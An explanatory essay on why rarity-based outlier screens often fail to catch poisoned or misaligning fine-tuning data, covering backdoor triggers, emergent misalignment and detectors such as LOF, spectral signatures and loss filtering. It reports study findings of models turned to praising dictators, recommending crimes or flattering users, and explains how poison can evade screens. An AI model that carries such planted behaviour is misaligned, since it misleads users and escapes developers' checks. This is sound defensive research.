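# When rarity fails as a sign of harmful training data

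## The argument for flagging rare training examples

Data screening means checking the text that a language model will learn from and removing examples that would make the model behave badly. One common method is to use a program to compare each training example with the others, then treat the least similar ones as suspect. Fraud investigators and network administrators used this approach long before anyone trained a chatbot. It relies on the rarity assumption, which holds that examples unlike most of the dataset are the harmful ones.

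A language model is a program that continues text using billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the program predicts each next word in a passage, and the training process shifts the numbers slightly to make the actual word more probable. After enough passages, the numbers encode a great deal about grammar, facts and manners, though nobody wrote any of it down as a rule. Developers first train the model on a huge, general body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, typically conversations that pair a user's request with a reply worth imitating. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), an account of building the language model Apertus, describes fine-tuning as the stage that aligns behavior, safety and preferences with a project's goals. The model imitates whatever the replies have in common,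 including habits that nobody meant to teach.

### How harm gets into the data

Misaligned training data are examples that make a model trained on them behave in ways its developers do not want. Some are poisoned, meaning that someone planted them to change the trained model's behavior. Poisoned examples often tie a trigger, such as an odd phrase, to a behavior the attacker chose, a set-up that *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) studies. Model providers let customers fine-tune on their own data, so an attacker can sometimes insert such examples just by uploading a file. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) cites an attack that worked with ten planted examples alongside benign data. Other misaligned examples are mistakes, such as wrong medical answers or code with security holes. Still others look harmless but do harm by accident. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) searched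 Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, for harmless-looking examples that weaken a model's safety, and removed the worst-scoring fifth of the data.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example can cause broad bad behavior, which is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts the experiment that made it known, in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. Other data can cause this too, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) works with thirteen datasets that do. Even a small share of bad examples can be enough. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and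 colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code into ordinary helpful chat, and at a share of 5% the model still misbehaved when the prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings.

An example is harmful because of its effect on the trained model, and that effect often can't be determined from the text alone. When Betley's team presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, most of the misalignment went away. (In GPT-4.1, Dubiński and colleagues brought much of it back by adding cues from the training prompts to the test questions.) The effect also depends on the model. According to *DataShield* (2026), fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, causes no obvious loss of safety in Llama 3 but a severe loss in Qwen2.5. The other training examples matter too. In *Homeopathic Learning*, a model trained only on poisoned lists of numbers never picked up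 the planted habit of answering in German, but mixing in clean lists brought it out. Rarity describes how an example compares with the others in the data. Nothing guarantees that rarity and harm go together, so the rarity assumption needs an argument.

### What a screen does, and how to grade it

Suppose a fine-tuning dataset contains 10,000 conversations, 100 of which teach the model to flatter users, a behavior known as sycophancy. In a typical one of these, the user says they plan to put their life savings into high-risk investments, and the assistant praises their instinct. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same exchange as a test question for sycophancy. The developer does not know which conversations teach flattery, or that any do.

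It is realistic for 1% of fine-tuning examples to be poisoned. Parekh (2026) writes in *CANARY* that this share can implant harmful behavior, and that the behavior doesn't appear in the model's generated text until the share passes 7.5%. Reading the finished model's answers is therefore not a safe substitute for checking the data.

A data screen scores each conversation and either removes those above a threshold or sends them to a person for review. Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in *Anomaly Detection*, describe the output as a ranked list, from which an analyst can take the top few or everything past a cutoff. The threshold is often set to flag a fixed share of the data. *DataShield* and *Follow the Gradient* both score examples by estimated damage to safety, drop the highest-scoring 20%, and fine-tune on the rest. A rarity screen works the same way but uses an outlier score, which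 measures how far an example departs from the rest of the dataset. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), for instance, runs three text anomaly detectors over contributed fine-tuning data, with the cutoff set to flag 2%.

Suppose a rarity screen flags 300 of the 10,000 conversations, and 60 of those turn out to be flattering.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
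| Flattering | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless | 240 | 9,660 | 9,900 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful examples that a screen flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless examples that it flags, here 240 of 9,900, or about 2.4%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are harmful, here 60 of 300, or 20%. A developer who deletes everything flagged loses four harmless conversations for each harmful one removed, and still trains on 40 flattering ones. Precision is low despite the low false-positive rate because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1, so even a small share of them makes up most of the flagged examples.

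Unlike these numbers, AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a score ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one. With 100 flattering conversations and 9,900 harmless ones, the dataset has 990,000 such pairs. If the flattering conversation has the higher outlier score in 792,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.8. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means that the harmful examples tend to look more ordinary than the harmless ones. For comparison, a forecaster that Chen and colleagues built to predict whether a whole dataset will misalign a model reached 0.801, while leading language models that answered the question directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

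### Why rarity appeals

Every screen needs a basis for scoring examples, and the obvious options are expensive or narrow. One option is to have people label a sample of conversations as good or bad, then train a classifier on those labels. Chandola and colleagues consider accurate and representative labels often prohibitively expensive. They add that labels covering every kind of bad example are harder to get than labels for normal ones, partly because new kinds keep appearing. In *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, volunteers annotated a representative subset by hand just so the developers could evaluate and calibrate their candidate classifiers.

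Another option is to filter for a list of known harms. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions sexual content and sensitive personal information among the things that automated filters caught in the model's pretraining text, with detection tailored to individual harms still to come. Such a list covers only what its compilers thought of, and is unlikely to catch praise for a terrible investment. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training on certain sets of false statements can misalign a model, yet two content classifiers, Llama Guard 4 and a GPT-4o judge, flagged at most 2.25% of the completions in any of the false-fact sets. The classifiers were working, since they flagged 75.8% and 95.5% of a set of bad medical advice. These results count against relying on known harms, but they don't support using rarity instead, because the false-fact sets that misaligned models differed from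 those that didn't in wording tied to each fact, and nothing marked the damaging version as the one to drop.

A rarity screen needs neither labels nor a list of known harms. Goldstein and Uchida (2016), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Multivariate Data*, describe methods of this kind as scoring data solely on its intrinsic properties. Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, explain why this is useful in computer security. Defenders can write a signature for an attack only once the attack exists, whereas a detector of unusual activity might catch a new attack the first time it appears. This appeals to anyone worried about harms that nobody has thought of yet. Without labels, however, the screen has to rely on assumptions about anomalies. *SetAD* (2025) describes these assumptions as strong and often implicit, gives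 low density as an example, and warns that they may not hold for every type of anomaly.

### Three things "rare" can mean

To compare conversations, a program first turns each one into a representation, a list of numbers that stands for the example in comparisons. The model's internal activations as it reads the text can serve as the list. Similar conversations get similar lists, so one can picture the dataset as a cloud of points, thick in some places and thin in others. "Harmful examples are rare" might then mean any of the following:

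- Harm makes up a small share of the dataset. This is a count, and it involves no distances at all.
- A harmful example lies in a thinly populated region of the representation. Its density is low: few other examples of any kind lie near it.
- A harmful example is unlike a trusted reference set, a collection of examples that someone has already checked and found good. The rest of the dataset does not enter into it.

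People easily confuse these concepts. Goldstein and Uchida define anomalies as both different from the norm and few in number, but Gates and Taylor argue that these are separate concepts, since "anomalous" describes a deviation regardless of how often it happens. Unlikeness to a trusted set also differs from low density because someone must first certify the set as normal, which is a form of labeling. *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (2025) criticizes researchers for often calling a method "unsupervised" when it learned from normal data only.

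Suppose that the 100 flattering conversations all come from one template, with the names and investments changed. They make up only 1% of the dataset, but each has 99 near-duplicates, so they lie in a dense region. If their tone matches the friendly, fluent replies in the trusted set, they also resemble the reference data. A density score would rank a lone harmless question about Faroese grammar as far more suspicious. Goldstein and Uchida illustrate the problem with three points clustered away from the rest, and ask whether they are three anomalies or one small regular cluster. They would give such points a middling score. *Deep Active Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2018) states more generally that, without further information, it is impossible to know whether the anomalies are the dense cluster, the scattered points, or some of each.

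### The four premises

Written out in full, the case for flagging rare examples has four premises.

1. Harmful examples are a small minority of the dataset.
2. Harmful examples lie where examples are sparse.
3. What lies where examples are sparse is mostly harmful.
4. The harmful examples do not themselves distort the estimate of normal.

If all of them hold, a developer can flag the sparse regions, remove most of the harm and lose little else.

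Gates and Taylor criticized the reasoning behind intrusion detection in much the same way. They counted nine assumptions in the 1987 paper by Dorothy Denning that began the field, including that attacks are rare, that attacks are anomalous, that anomalous activity is malicious, and that attack-free training data exists. They thought that equating anomalous activity with malicious activity may have been right for a single computer in 1987 but was wrong for networks. On one arbitrary day, a single laboratory logged about 8 million connection attempts from scanners, more than double its successful incoming connections, so attacks were not rare there. Another team detected eight classes of traffic anomaly, only four of which were even potentially malicious. Network traffic is very different from fine-tuning conversations, so these counts do not transfer, but they do show that one premise can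 fail independently of the others.

Recall depends on premises 2 and 4. The screen finds the flattering conversations only if they lie in sparse regions and have not shifted the estimate of normal toward themselves. Precision depends on premises 3 and 4. The sparse regions must contain little besides harmful examples, and the harmful examples must not have shifted the estimate so far that good conversations look abnormal.

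Premises 2 and 3 sound alike but are converses, so either can hold without the other. If 90 of the 100 flattering conversations lie in sparse regions, along with 900 harmless ones about rare diseases, chess problems and Faroese grammar, flagging everything in those regions gives a recall of 90% and a precision of 9%. If the sparse regions instead hold only ten conversations, eight of them flattering, precision is 80% and recall is 8%.

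The literature on anomaly detection gives some reason to doubt premises 2 and 3. On premise 2, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, point out that several well-known methods implicitly assume anomalies are spread evenly over the whole space, but the template conversations are clustered together. On premise 3, they give the example of cats. If cats are the norm, a dog is an anomaly in the strict sense because it comes from a different source, while a LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is only an outlier. Essentially the same methods detect both, so a screen that flags the dog will tend to flag the LaPerm as well.

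Premise 1 matters mainly because it supports the other premises. A method that learns what is normal from the bulk of the data needs the bulk to be good, and Chandola and colleagues warn of many false alarms when it is not. A screen that flags a fixed share of a dataset can also catch a larger fraction of the harm when less of the data is harmful. If 10% of the dataset is harmful, a screen that flags 2% can catch at most a fifth of the harm. But premise 3 is harder to satisfy when harmful examples are few. If the dataset contains only 100 flattering conversations, 100 harmless but unusual examples are enough to make premise 3 false.

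Premise 4 is easy to miss because the usual definition of an anomaly leaves it implicit. Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as a point with low probability under the distribution of normal data. The developer in the running example does not have that distribution and must estimate it from 10,000 conversations with the hundred flattering ones mixed in. A trusted reference set would avoid this problem, but building one requires the same checking that makes labels expensive.

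For planted triggers, at least, even a cleverer screen would need premises like these. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that, without information about the structure of the data, an attacker's trigger is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs there naturally. Defenders typically fill this gap by assuming that the planted examples are outliers. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the attack is the strongest feature in the training data, and build their detector on that assumption.

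## How density and outlier scores rank examples

A rarity screen can use any of several outlier scores, and an example that ranks first under one can rank near the bottom under another.

### Neighbors, centers and random cuts

The simplest score is the distance from an example to its k-th nearest neighbor in the representation, where the developer chooses k. If k is 1, two nearly identical harmful examples both score close to zero, so a larger value is safer. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) sets k to 5, so even five near-copies score high if they lie far from everything else. The 100 flattering conversations built from one template would still score low.

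Raw distance also means different things in different parts of a dataset. Fine-tuning data might hold a thousand near-identical customer-service replies next to a thousand loosely related essays, and a gap that is normal between essays would be odd between replies. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF*, proposed a remedy in 2000, which was to compare each example's surroundings with those of its neighbors. Their local outlier factor (LOF) takes four steps:

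1. For every example, find the k nearest neighbors and note the distance to the k-th.
2. Measure the distance from the example to each neighbor. If this is shorter than the neighbor's own k-th distance, use the neighbor's figure instead, which smooths out chance variation among very close points.
3. Average these distances and divide 1 by the result. This is the example's local density.
4. Divide the average local density of the neighbors by the example's own.

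The local outlier factor (LOF) is about 1 for an example deep inside a cluster, whether the cluster is tight or loose, and higher for an example much more isolated than its neighbors. Breunig and colleagues illustrate this with 400 points in a loose cluster, 100 in a tight one, and two strays, one of which lies just outside the tight cluster. If the gaps within the loose cluster are wider than the gap between that stray and the tight cluster, any distance cutoff that flags the stray also flags members of the loose cluster, but LOF can flag the stray without flagging them.

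Mahalanobis distance ignores neighbors and measures how far an example lies from the center of the whole dataset:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here μ is the average representation, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how widely the data spreads in each direction. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks distances along directions in which the data varies a lot, so the same deviation from the average counts for more in directions where the data varies little. Harmful examples can distort both μ and Σ, and robust covariance estimates are designed to limit this distortion.

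Ten examples on a line are enough to make these scores disagree. Put five at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, four at 100, 101, 102 and 103, and one at 108, and set k to 2. Five of the ten score as follows:

| Position | Distance to 2nd neighbor | LOF | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1.25 | 1.44 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 40 | 20 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 102 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 108 | 6 | 3.67 | 1.09 |

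The example at 108 ranks sixth of the ten by neighbor distance, because every member of the loose group has wider gaps around it. It ranks first by LOF, because its neighbors are packed much more tightly than it is, and third by Mahalanobis distance. The example at 40 ties for first by neighbor distance but ranks last by Mahalanobis distance, because it is the closest to the overall average of 61.4, though no examples are near that average. Premise 2 of the argument, that harmful examples lie where examples are sparse, can therefore be true under one score and false under another.

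An isolation forest avoids both distances and averages. Liu, Ting and Zhou (2012), in *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection*, start from the premise that anomalies are "few and different" and should therefore be easy to separate from everything else. The program draws a small random sample of the data, picks one coordinate at random, and cuts the sample in two at a random value. It keeps cutting the pieces until each point is alone, then repeats the whole process with many new samples. The score is

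s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n))

where E[h(x)] is the average number of cuts needed to isolate x, and c(n) is a typical number of cuts for a sample of n points. Scores near 1 mark points that the cuts isolate quickly, and scores below 0.5 mark ordinary ones. In the ten-point example, the first cut falls somewhere between 0 and 108. It isolates the example at 0 about 9% of the time and the one at 108 about 5% of the time. It can never isolate the one at 102, which needs a cut on each side.

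Scores like these can stop some attacks. Paudice and colleagues trained a spam filter on 200 emails, then added 40 computed to do as much damage as possible. The filter's error rate rose from 11.2% to 19.5%. Screening by distance to the fifth-nearest neighbor brought it back to 11.4%, and screening by LOF to 11.1%. But the conditions favored the defense. The detectors learned what was normal from 200 trusted emails, which the poison could not affect. Nothing limited how unusual the poison emails could look, either, and the most damaging ones ended up far from any real email. When the attacker only changed the labels on ordinary emails, the poison did less damage to an undefended filter but was much harder to detect.

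### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, designed a score for finding backdoors, the learned links between a trigger and an attacker's chosen behavior. In their experiments, the attacker added a small mark to pictures of, say, airplanes, labeled them as birds, and slipped them into the training data. The trained network then classified most marked airplanes as birds but handled unmarked pictures normally. The defense works like this:

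1. Train a network on the whole dataset, poison included.
2. For each class, take the network's internal representation R(xᵢ) of every example and subtract the class average R̄. This centers the data.
3. Find the direction v along which the centered representations vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction, τᵢ = [(R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v]².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number thought to be poisoned, and train a new network on the rest.

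Spectral signatures score examples only along the direction of greatest variance, whereas Mahalanobis distance discounts departures along that direction. The method rests on the theory that the poison causes the spread in that direction. A trigger predicts the label very reliably, so training tends to amplify it in the representation, and the poisoned examples all shift the same way. Tran and colleagues measured the spread along this direction by the top singular value. Adding marked airplanes to the birds raised it from 1,194 to 1,613, and adding marked cars to the cats raised it from 1,017 to 1,884.

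The spectral score provably separates poisoned from clean examples, apart from a small fraction of each, if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε. Here ε is the share of the class that is poisoned, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. The guarantee requires more separation as the poison gets rarer, from about 7.7σ when 10% of the class is poisoned to about 24.5σ when 1% is, though the method may succeed with less. A lone harmful example barely changes the direction of greatest variance, so a spectral score depends on the poison being a sizable group shifted in the same direction.

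The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. With 500 poisoned images added to one class, a single round of removal left between 0 and 7 of them in each of the eight attacks that Tran and colleagues highlight. With 250 added, it left between 0 and 57. In the worst case, the retrained network misclassified 2.0% of marked images as the attacker wanted, down from 74.2%. A network trained on clean data did so for 1.2% of them. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%.

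The procedure has low precision because it removes the same number of examples from every class, as the developer doesn't know which class is poisoned. With 500 poisoned images in one of ten classes, it removes 7,500 images, at least 7,000 of them harmless. CIFAR-10 has enough redundant images that losing these matters little, but a small fine-tuning dataset might not.

The same calculation failed on raw pixels because clean images differ from one another so much that a small mark adds little to the overall variance. When Tran and colleagues scored the learned representations by their length, or by their projection onto a random direction, the scores of clean and poisoned images overlapped heavily. The method needed both a representation that amplified the trigger and a score measured along a direction that separated poisoned images from clean ones.

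Tran and colleagues also tested whether more variety among the clean examples would hide the poison. They merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class and added marked cars to it, and the method still removed every marked car. This is encouraging for fine-tuning data, although chat transcripts vary far more than pictures of two animals. But when Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested spectral signatures against six attacks on the same photographs in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, the method did well against two and poorly against four. They suggest that complex triggers covering the whole image, such as a faint wave pattern, do not produce a distinct enough representation.

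Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested the method on language models that summarize computer code. They planted triggers in the training data, such as a line of code that does nothing, and paired them with a summary saying that the function loads safely from disk. Without a defense, the attack worked every time, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned. Earlier work on code had, by default, used ten directions of high variance instead of one and removed 1.5 times as many examples as were poisoned. Le and colleagues tested 252 combinations of 28 settings, three kinds of trigger and three poisoning rates.

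The default setting was suboptimal in six of the nine attack scenarios. In those six, the best setting lowered the attack's success rate by an average of 41.67 percentage points. When 5% of the data was poisoned and the triggers varied from example to example, the success rate fell from 100% to 4.29%. But at 10% poisoning with the same kind of trigger, even the best setting left it at 99.02%. On a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, a tuned setting halved the success rate for two kinds of trigger and had no effect on the third.

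The best number of directions depended on the share of poisoned examples. At 1%, the attack succeeded 10.8% of the time on average with ten or more directions, compared with 97.8% with three or fewer. This fits the 2018 proof, since a small group of poisoned examples adds too little variance to dominate the main direction and may show up only in a later one. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions worked slightly better, but the differences were within the margin of error.

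A developer would struggle to use these results directly because Le and colleagues identified the best settings by retraining the model and testing it with the attacker's trigger, which the developer would not have. They suggest guessing the poisoning rate from an unexpected jump in test performance. Recall was also an unreliable guide to safety. Across all settings, its rank correlation with protection was only 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that was clean. At a poisoning rate of 5%, one setting left a dataset that was 99.83% clean, but a fixed trigger still worked 28% of the time.

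### Training loss and the choice of checkpoint

Language models provide another score that needs no distances at all. Since a model works by predicting the next word, a program can check how well it predicts a given text. For a text of T words, the average loss is

L = −(1/T) × [log p(w₁) + log p(w₂) + … + log p(w_T)]

where p(w_t) is the probability that the model gave to the t-th word after reading the ones before it. (Models actually work with word fragments called tokens, but the principle is the same.) Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Under this score, an example counts as rare if the model predicts it badly.

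A filter called ONION applies the idea to single words, deleting those that make a sentence much harder to predict. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, tested it on four question-answering datasets with nonsense triggers such as "cf", which should be easy to detect. The attack's success rate fell to 5.91% on one dataset but stayed above 91% on the other three.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of using loss to screen whole fine-tuning examples in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to classify texts as positive or negative, using ten datasets of about 500 examples each. They planted 100 negative texts in this data that mentioned James Bond but were labeled "positive". After ten epochs (complete passes through the data), the model misclassified 92.8% of new negative texts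 that mentioned James Bond.

To find the poison, Wan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the poisoned data for two epochs, computed its loss on every example, and removed the examples with the highest loss. Discarding 6.3% of the training set removed half the poison. The set had about 5,000 examples, so roughly 315 were discarded, and about 50 of those were poisoned, a precision of around 16%. A model retrained on the remaining data misjudged 35.2% of the James Bond texts, and its accuracy on ordinary examples dropped by 3.0%.

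The result depended heavily on how long the scoring model had trained. Removing half the poison meant discarding 22.4% of the training set with no fine-tuning, and 53.2% with six epochs instead of two. Removing half the poison by discarding examples at random means discarding 50% of the set, so the filter was slightly worse than chance after six epochs.

Before fine-tuning, the model has not learned the task, so it predicts many harmless answers badly too. After two epochs it has learned the general pattern that hostile reviews are labeled "negative", so a hostile review labeled "positive" has a high loss. After six epochs the model has memorized many individual examples, including the poisoned ones. It now gives their wrong labels a high probability, so the same examples have a low loss.

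A developer would therefore need to stop training at the right moment. Wan and colleagues could tell that two epochs worked better than six because they knew which examples were poisoned. Without that knowledge, a developer sees three different rankings and has no obvious way to choose among them.

### The opposite rule

Li and colleagues recommend flagging the examples with the lowest loss. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned, using nine different attacks. In all nine, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones, and in six it was almost zero after two epochs. The stronger the attack, the faster the loss fell. They argue that a trigger gives the network a shortcut. A network needs far fewer epochs to learn that a checkered patch means "class 0" than to learn to recognize a cat in any pose. An attacker who makes the trigger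 harder to learn also weakens the attack or needs more poisoned images.

Simply flagging low-loss images did not work well, though. After 20 epochs, the 1% of images with the lowest loss were 26% poisoned on CIFAR-10, 89% on a set of traffic signs, and 21% on a subset of the photograph collection ImageNet. By that point the networks had learned many clean images just as thoroughly. Li and colleagues therefore changed the training procedure. Whenever an image's loss fell below 0.5, training pushed it back up. Clean images hovered around that level, while the poisoned ones fell so quickly that they slipped below it anyway. With this change, every image in the lowest 1% was poisoned on all three datasets. (This test used only the simplest attack, a fixed pattern stamped on each image.)

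They then trained the network to unlearn the flagged images. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.73% to 7.69%, even though the screen had flagged only about a tenth of the poisoned images. Unlearning this small share weakened the whole backdoor because the flagged images had the same trigger as the other poisoned images. Only deleting the flagged images would have left about nine-tenths of the poisoned images in the training data.

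Wan and colleagues describe their poisoned examples as outliers that take longer to learn than ordinary data. After two epochs, the attack succeeded only 21.4% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary examples was within 4.5% of its final level. They recommended removing high-loss examples, whereas the other group found that poison is learned early and recommended isolating low-loss ones. Each rule would tend to keep the poison and flag harmless examples if applied to the other group's data.

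Differences between the two experiments may explain the disagreement. Li and colleagues trained networks on data that was 10% poisoned, usually with one visual pattern and always with a single target class, and the loss on poisoned examples fell faster when there were more of them. In Wan and colleagues' data, only about 2% was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary name. Their language model had already learned from earlier training to associate hostile words with negative opinions, and the poison had to overcome that association. Neither group tested these factors against each other, so this explanation is partly a guess. The difference between images and text doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Li and colleagues cite an earlier study of image classifiers that were more accurate on clean examples early in training.

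Low loss means that a model has learned an example well, and models can learn harmful examples quickly or slowly. To screen by loss, a developer needs to know whether the model will learn the poison quickly or slowly, which depends on the attack, the amount of poison, the model and the length of training. Flagging examples with either very low or very high loss would cover both cases, but it would remove more harmless data and miss any poison with intermediate loss.

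Zhao and colleagues try to avoid this problem by scoring examples before fine-tuning begins. For each example, they compute the gradient, which is the change that training on it would make to the model's weights, and measure how evenly that change spreads over 16 independent directions. If pⱼ is the share in direction j, the score is −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16. It is near 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all are equal. They argue that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, whereas a poisoned one must also link the trigger to a new response, which spreads the change more widely. With 10% of the data poisoned, the method flagged every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, but on one of the datasets only 54% to 58% of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

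All of those attacks added the same invitation to click a malicious link, which stands out in an answer to a trivia question. Less conspicuous poison is harder to catch. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* mixed 5,040 harmless examples with 100 poisoned ones that read like ordinary training pairs, and most of the filters it tried, including anomaly detectors, caught none of the poisoned examples. Scoring examples one at a time also misses the effect in *Homeopathic Learning*, where clean examples brought out the planted behavior by helping the model learn which feature was the trigger.

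## What the contamination model assumes about harmful data

Statisticians have a standard way of describing a dataset that is partly bad, and with it one can work out exactly when low density is a sign of harm. Peter Huber introduced it in 1964:

m(x) = (1 − ε) p(x) + ε q(x)

Here p is the distribution of good examples, q is the distribution of harmful ones, and m is the mixture that the developer's dataset comes from. The contamination fraction ε is the share of the data that is harmful. Each training example is drawn independently, from q with probability ε and from p with probability 1 − ε. In the running example of 10,000 conversations, ε is 0.01, q produces the flattering conversations, and p produces all the others. In this model, q can be any distribution, so the harmful examples may be thinly scattered, tightly clustered or distributed almost exactly like the good ones.

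Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, likens Huber's model to an adversary who can add bad examples to a dataset but cannot change or remove the good ones. The survey concentrates on a stronger adversary, who inspects the whole sample and then replaces any share ε of it. Such an attacker could replace the 100 conversations in which the assistant talks someone out of a bad investment with 100 flattering ones. Even a perfect screen could not restore the deleted conversations. The attack on the spam filter that changed the labels of ordinary emails was of this kind, since each false label replaced a true one.

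Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, give an extreme example of what an adversary can do by removing data. Only one value in the example can appear more than once, and that value is the mean. Anyone with enough clean data can find the mean by looking for the repeated value, but an adversary who removes the repeats erases all information about it. Huber's adversary is weaker, so a rarity screen that fails under Huber's model also fails under the stronger model.

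Huber's model also assumes that every example is equally likely to be harmful before anyone looks at it. But fine-tuning data often comes from several sources, and a public forum may produce a larger share of harmful examples than a team of paid writers. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) drops this assumption. A screen that did the same would use a separate ε for each source.

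### When low density means harm

Out of N examples, about N × m(x) fall in a small region around x (taking its size as the unit), and about N × ε × q(x) of those are harmful. Dividing the second number by the first gives the probability that an example at x is harmful:

P(harmful | x) = ε q(x) / m(x)

An ideal screen would rank examples by this probability. A density screen ranks them by 1/m(x), which drops the numerator. Dropping ε doesn't change the order, because ε is the same for every example. Dropping q(x) doesn't change it either if q is constant, meaning that harmful examples are equally common in every part of the representation.

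The order can also hold when q varies, as long as harmful conversations thin out more slowly than conversations overall. A region with a tenth as many conversations as another of the same size should rank first if it has more than a tenth as many harmful ones. But a developer who knows nothing about q cannot check this condition, and a constant q is the usual way to guarantee it.

Suppose the representation has four regions of equal size. The harmless conversations are spread unevenly across them, and the 100 flattering ones are either spread evenly or concentrated where the harmless ones are most common.

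| Region | Harmless | Flattering, if even | Share harmful | Flattering, if concentrated | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money and careers | 4,910 | 25 | 0.5% | 90 | 1.8% |
| Coding help | 2,991 | 25 | 0.8% | 9 | 0.3% |
| Recipes | 1,499 | 25 | 1.6% | 1 | 0.07% |
| Rare diseases and Faroese grammar | 500 | 25 | 4.8% | 0 | 0% |

In the even case, the density ranking is entirely correct, and a developer who flags the sparsest region catches 25 flattering conversations. The ranking is exactly reversed in the concentrated case, so the same developer deletes 500 harmless conversations and catches no flattering ones. The concentrated case seems more likely, since the even case requires as much flattery about Faroese grammar as about money.

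*A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) traces the even-spread assumption to the common definition of anomalies as "not concentrated". Making this definition precise requires comparing the data with a reference distribution μ. An example x is then anomalous if h(x), its density relative to μ, is at most a threshold ρ.

Steinwart and colleagues prove that finding these examples is a classification problem in disguise. Generate artificial examples from μ and mix them with the real ones, ρ artificial examples for each real one. The probability that an example at x is real is then

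h(x) / (h(x) + ρ)

This is one half or less exactly when h(x) is at or below ρ. Flagging low-density examples therefore means flagging those that look more like the artificial data than the real data, with the artificial data standing in for q. Steinwart and colleagues note that using nearest-neighbor density estimates, for instance, implicitly assumes that μ is uniform. A developer worried about flattery could build μ from invented flattering conversations, but the resulting method would detect flattery and might miss all other harmful data.

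Ruff and colleagues call the even spread a "default uninformative prior" and prefer a better-informed guess about the anomalies if it is accurate. For the flattering conversations, assuming an even spread is a specific and rather implausible claim about where people get bad advice, although the word "uninformative" makes it sound cautious.

A developer who knew p would not need the assumption. Rearranging Huber's formula gives

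P(harmful | x) = 1 − (1 − ε) p(x) / m(x)

so ranking examples by m(x)/p(x) puts them in the right order whatever q is. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, build a detector on this fact, using one sample of known good examples and one unlabeled sample. It can find harmful examples even in a dense region if enough of them pile up there.

It can take many harmful conversations to produce a noticeable excess. In the concentrated case, the dataset has 5,000 conversations about money and careers, where a clean one of the same size would have about 4,960. That number typically varies by about 50 by chance, so nobody would notice an excess of about 40. The excess would be easier to detect in a smaller region. If the 90 flattering conversations fell in a region where a clean dataset would have only ten conversations, the excess would be obvious.

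### Density depends on the coordinates

Whether harm is spread "evenly" depends on the scale one uses to measure the data. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that a change of scale can alter which points have low density, even for someone who knows the density perfectly. In one dimension, if z = f(x) is a smooth, invertible change of coordinates, then

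m_Z(f(x)) = m_X(x) / |f′(x)|

The density falls where f stretches the scale, because the points move apart, and rises where f compresses it. If f stretches everything by the same factor, as in converting inches to centimeters, the order of the points by density stays the same.

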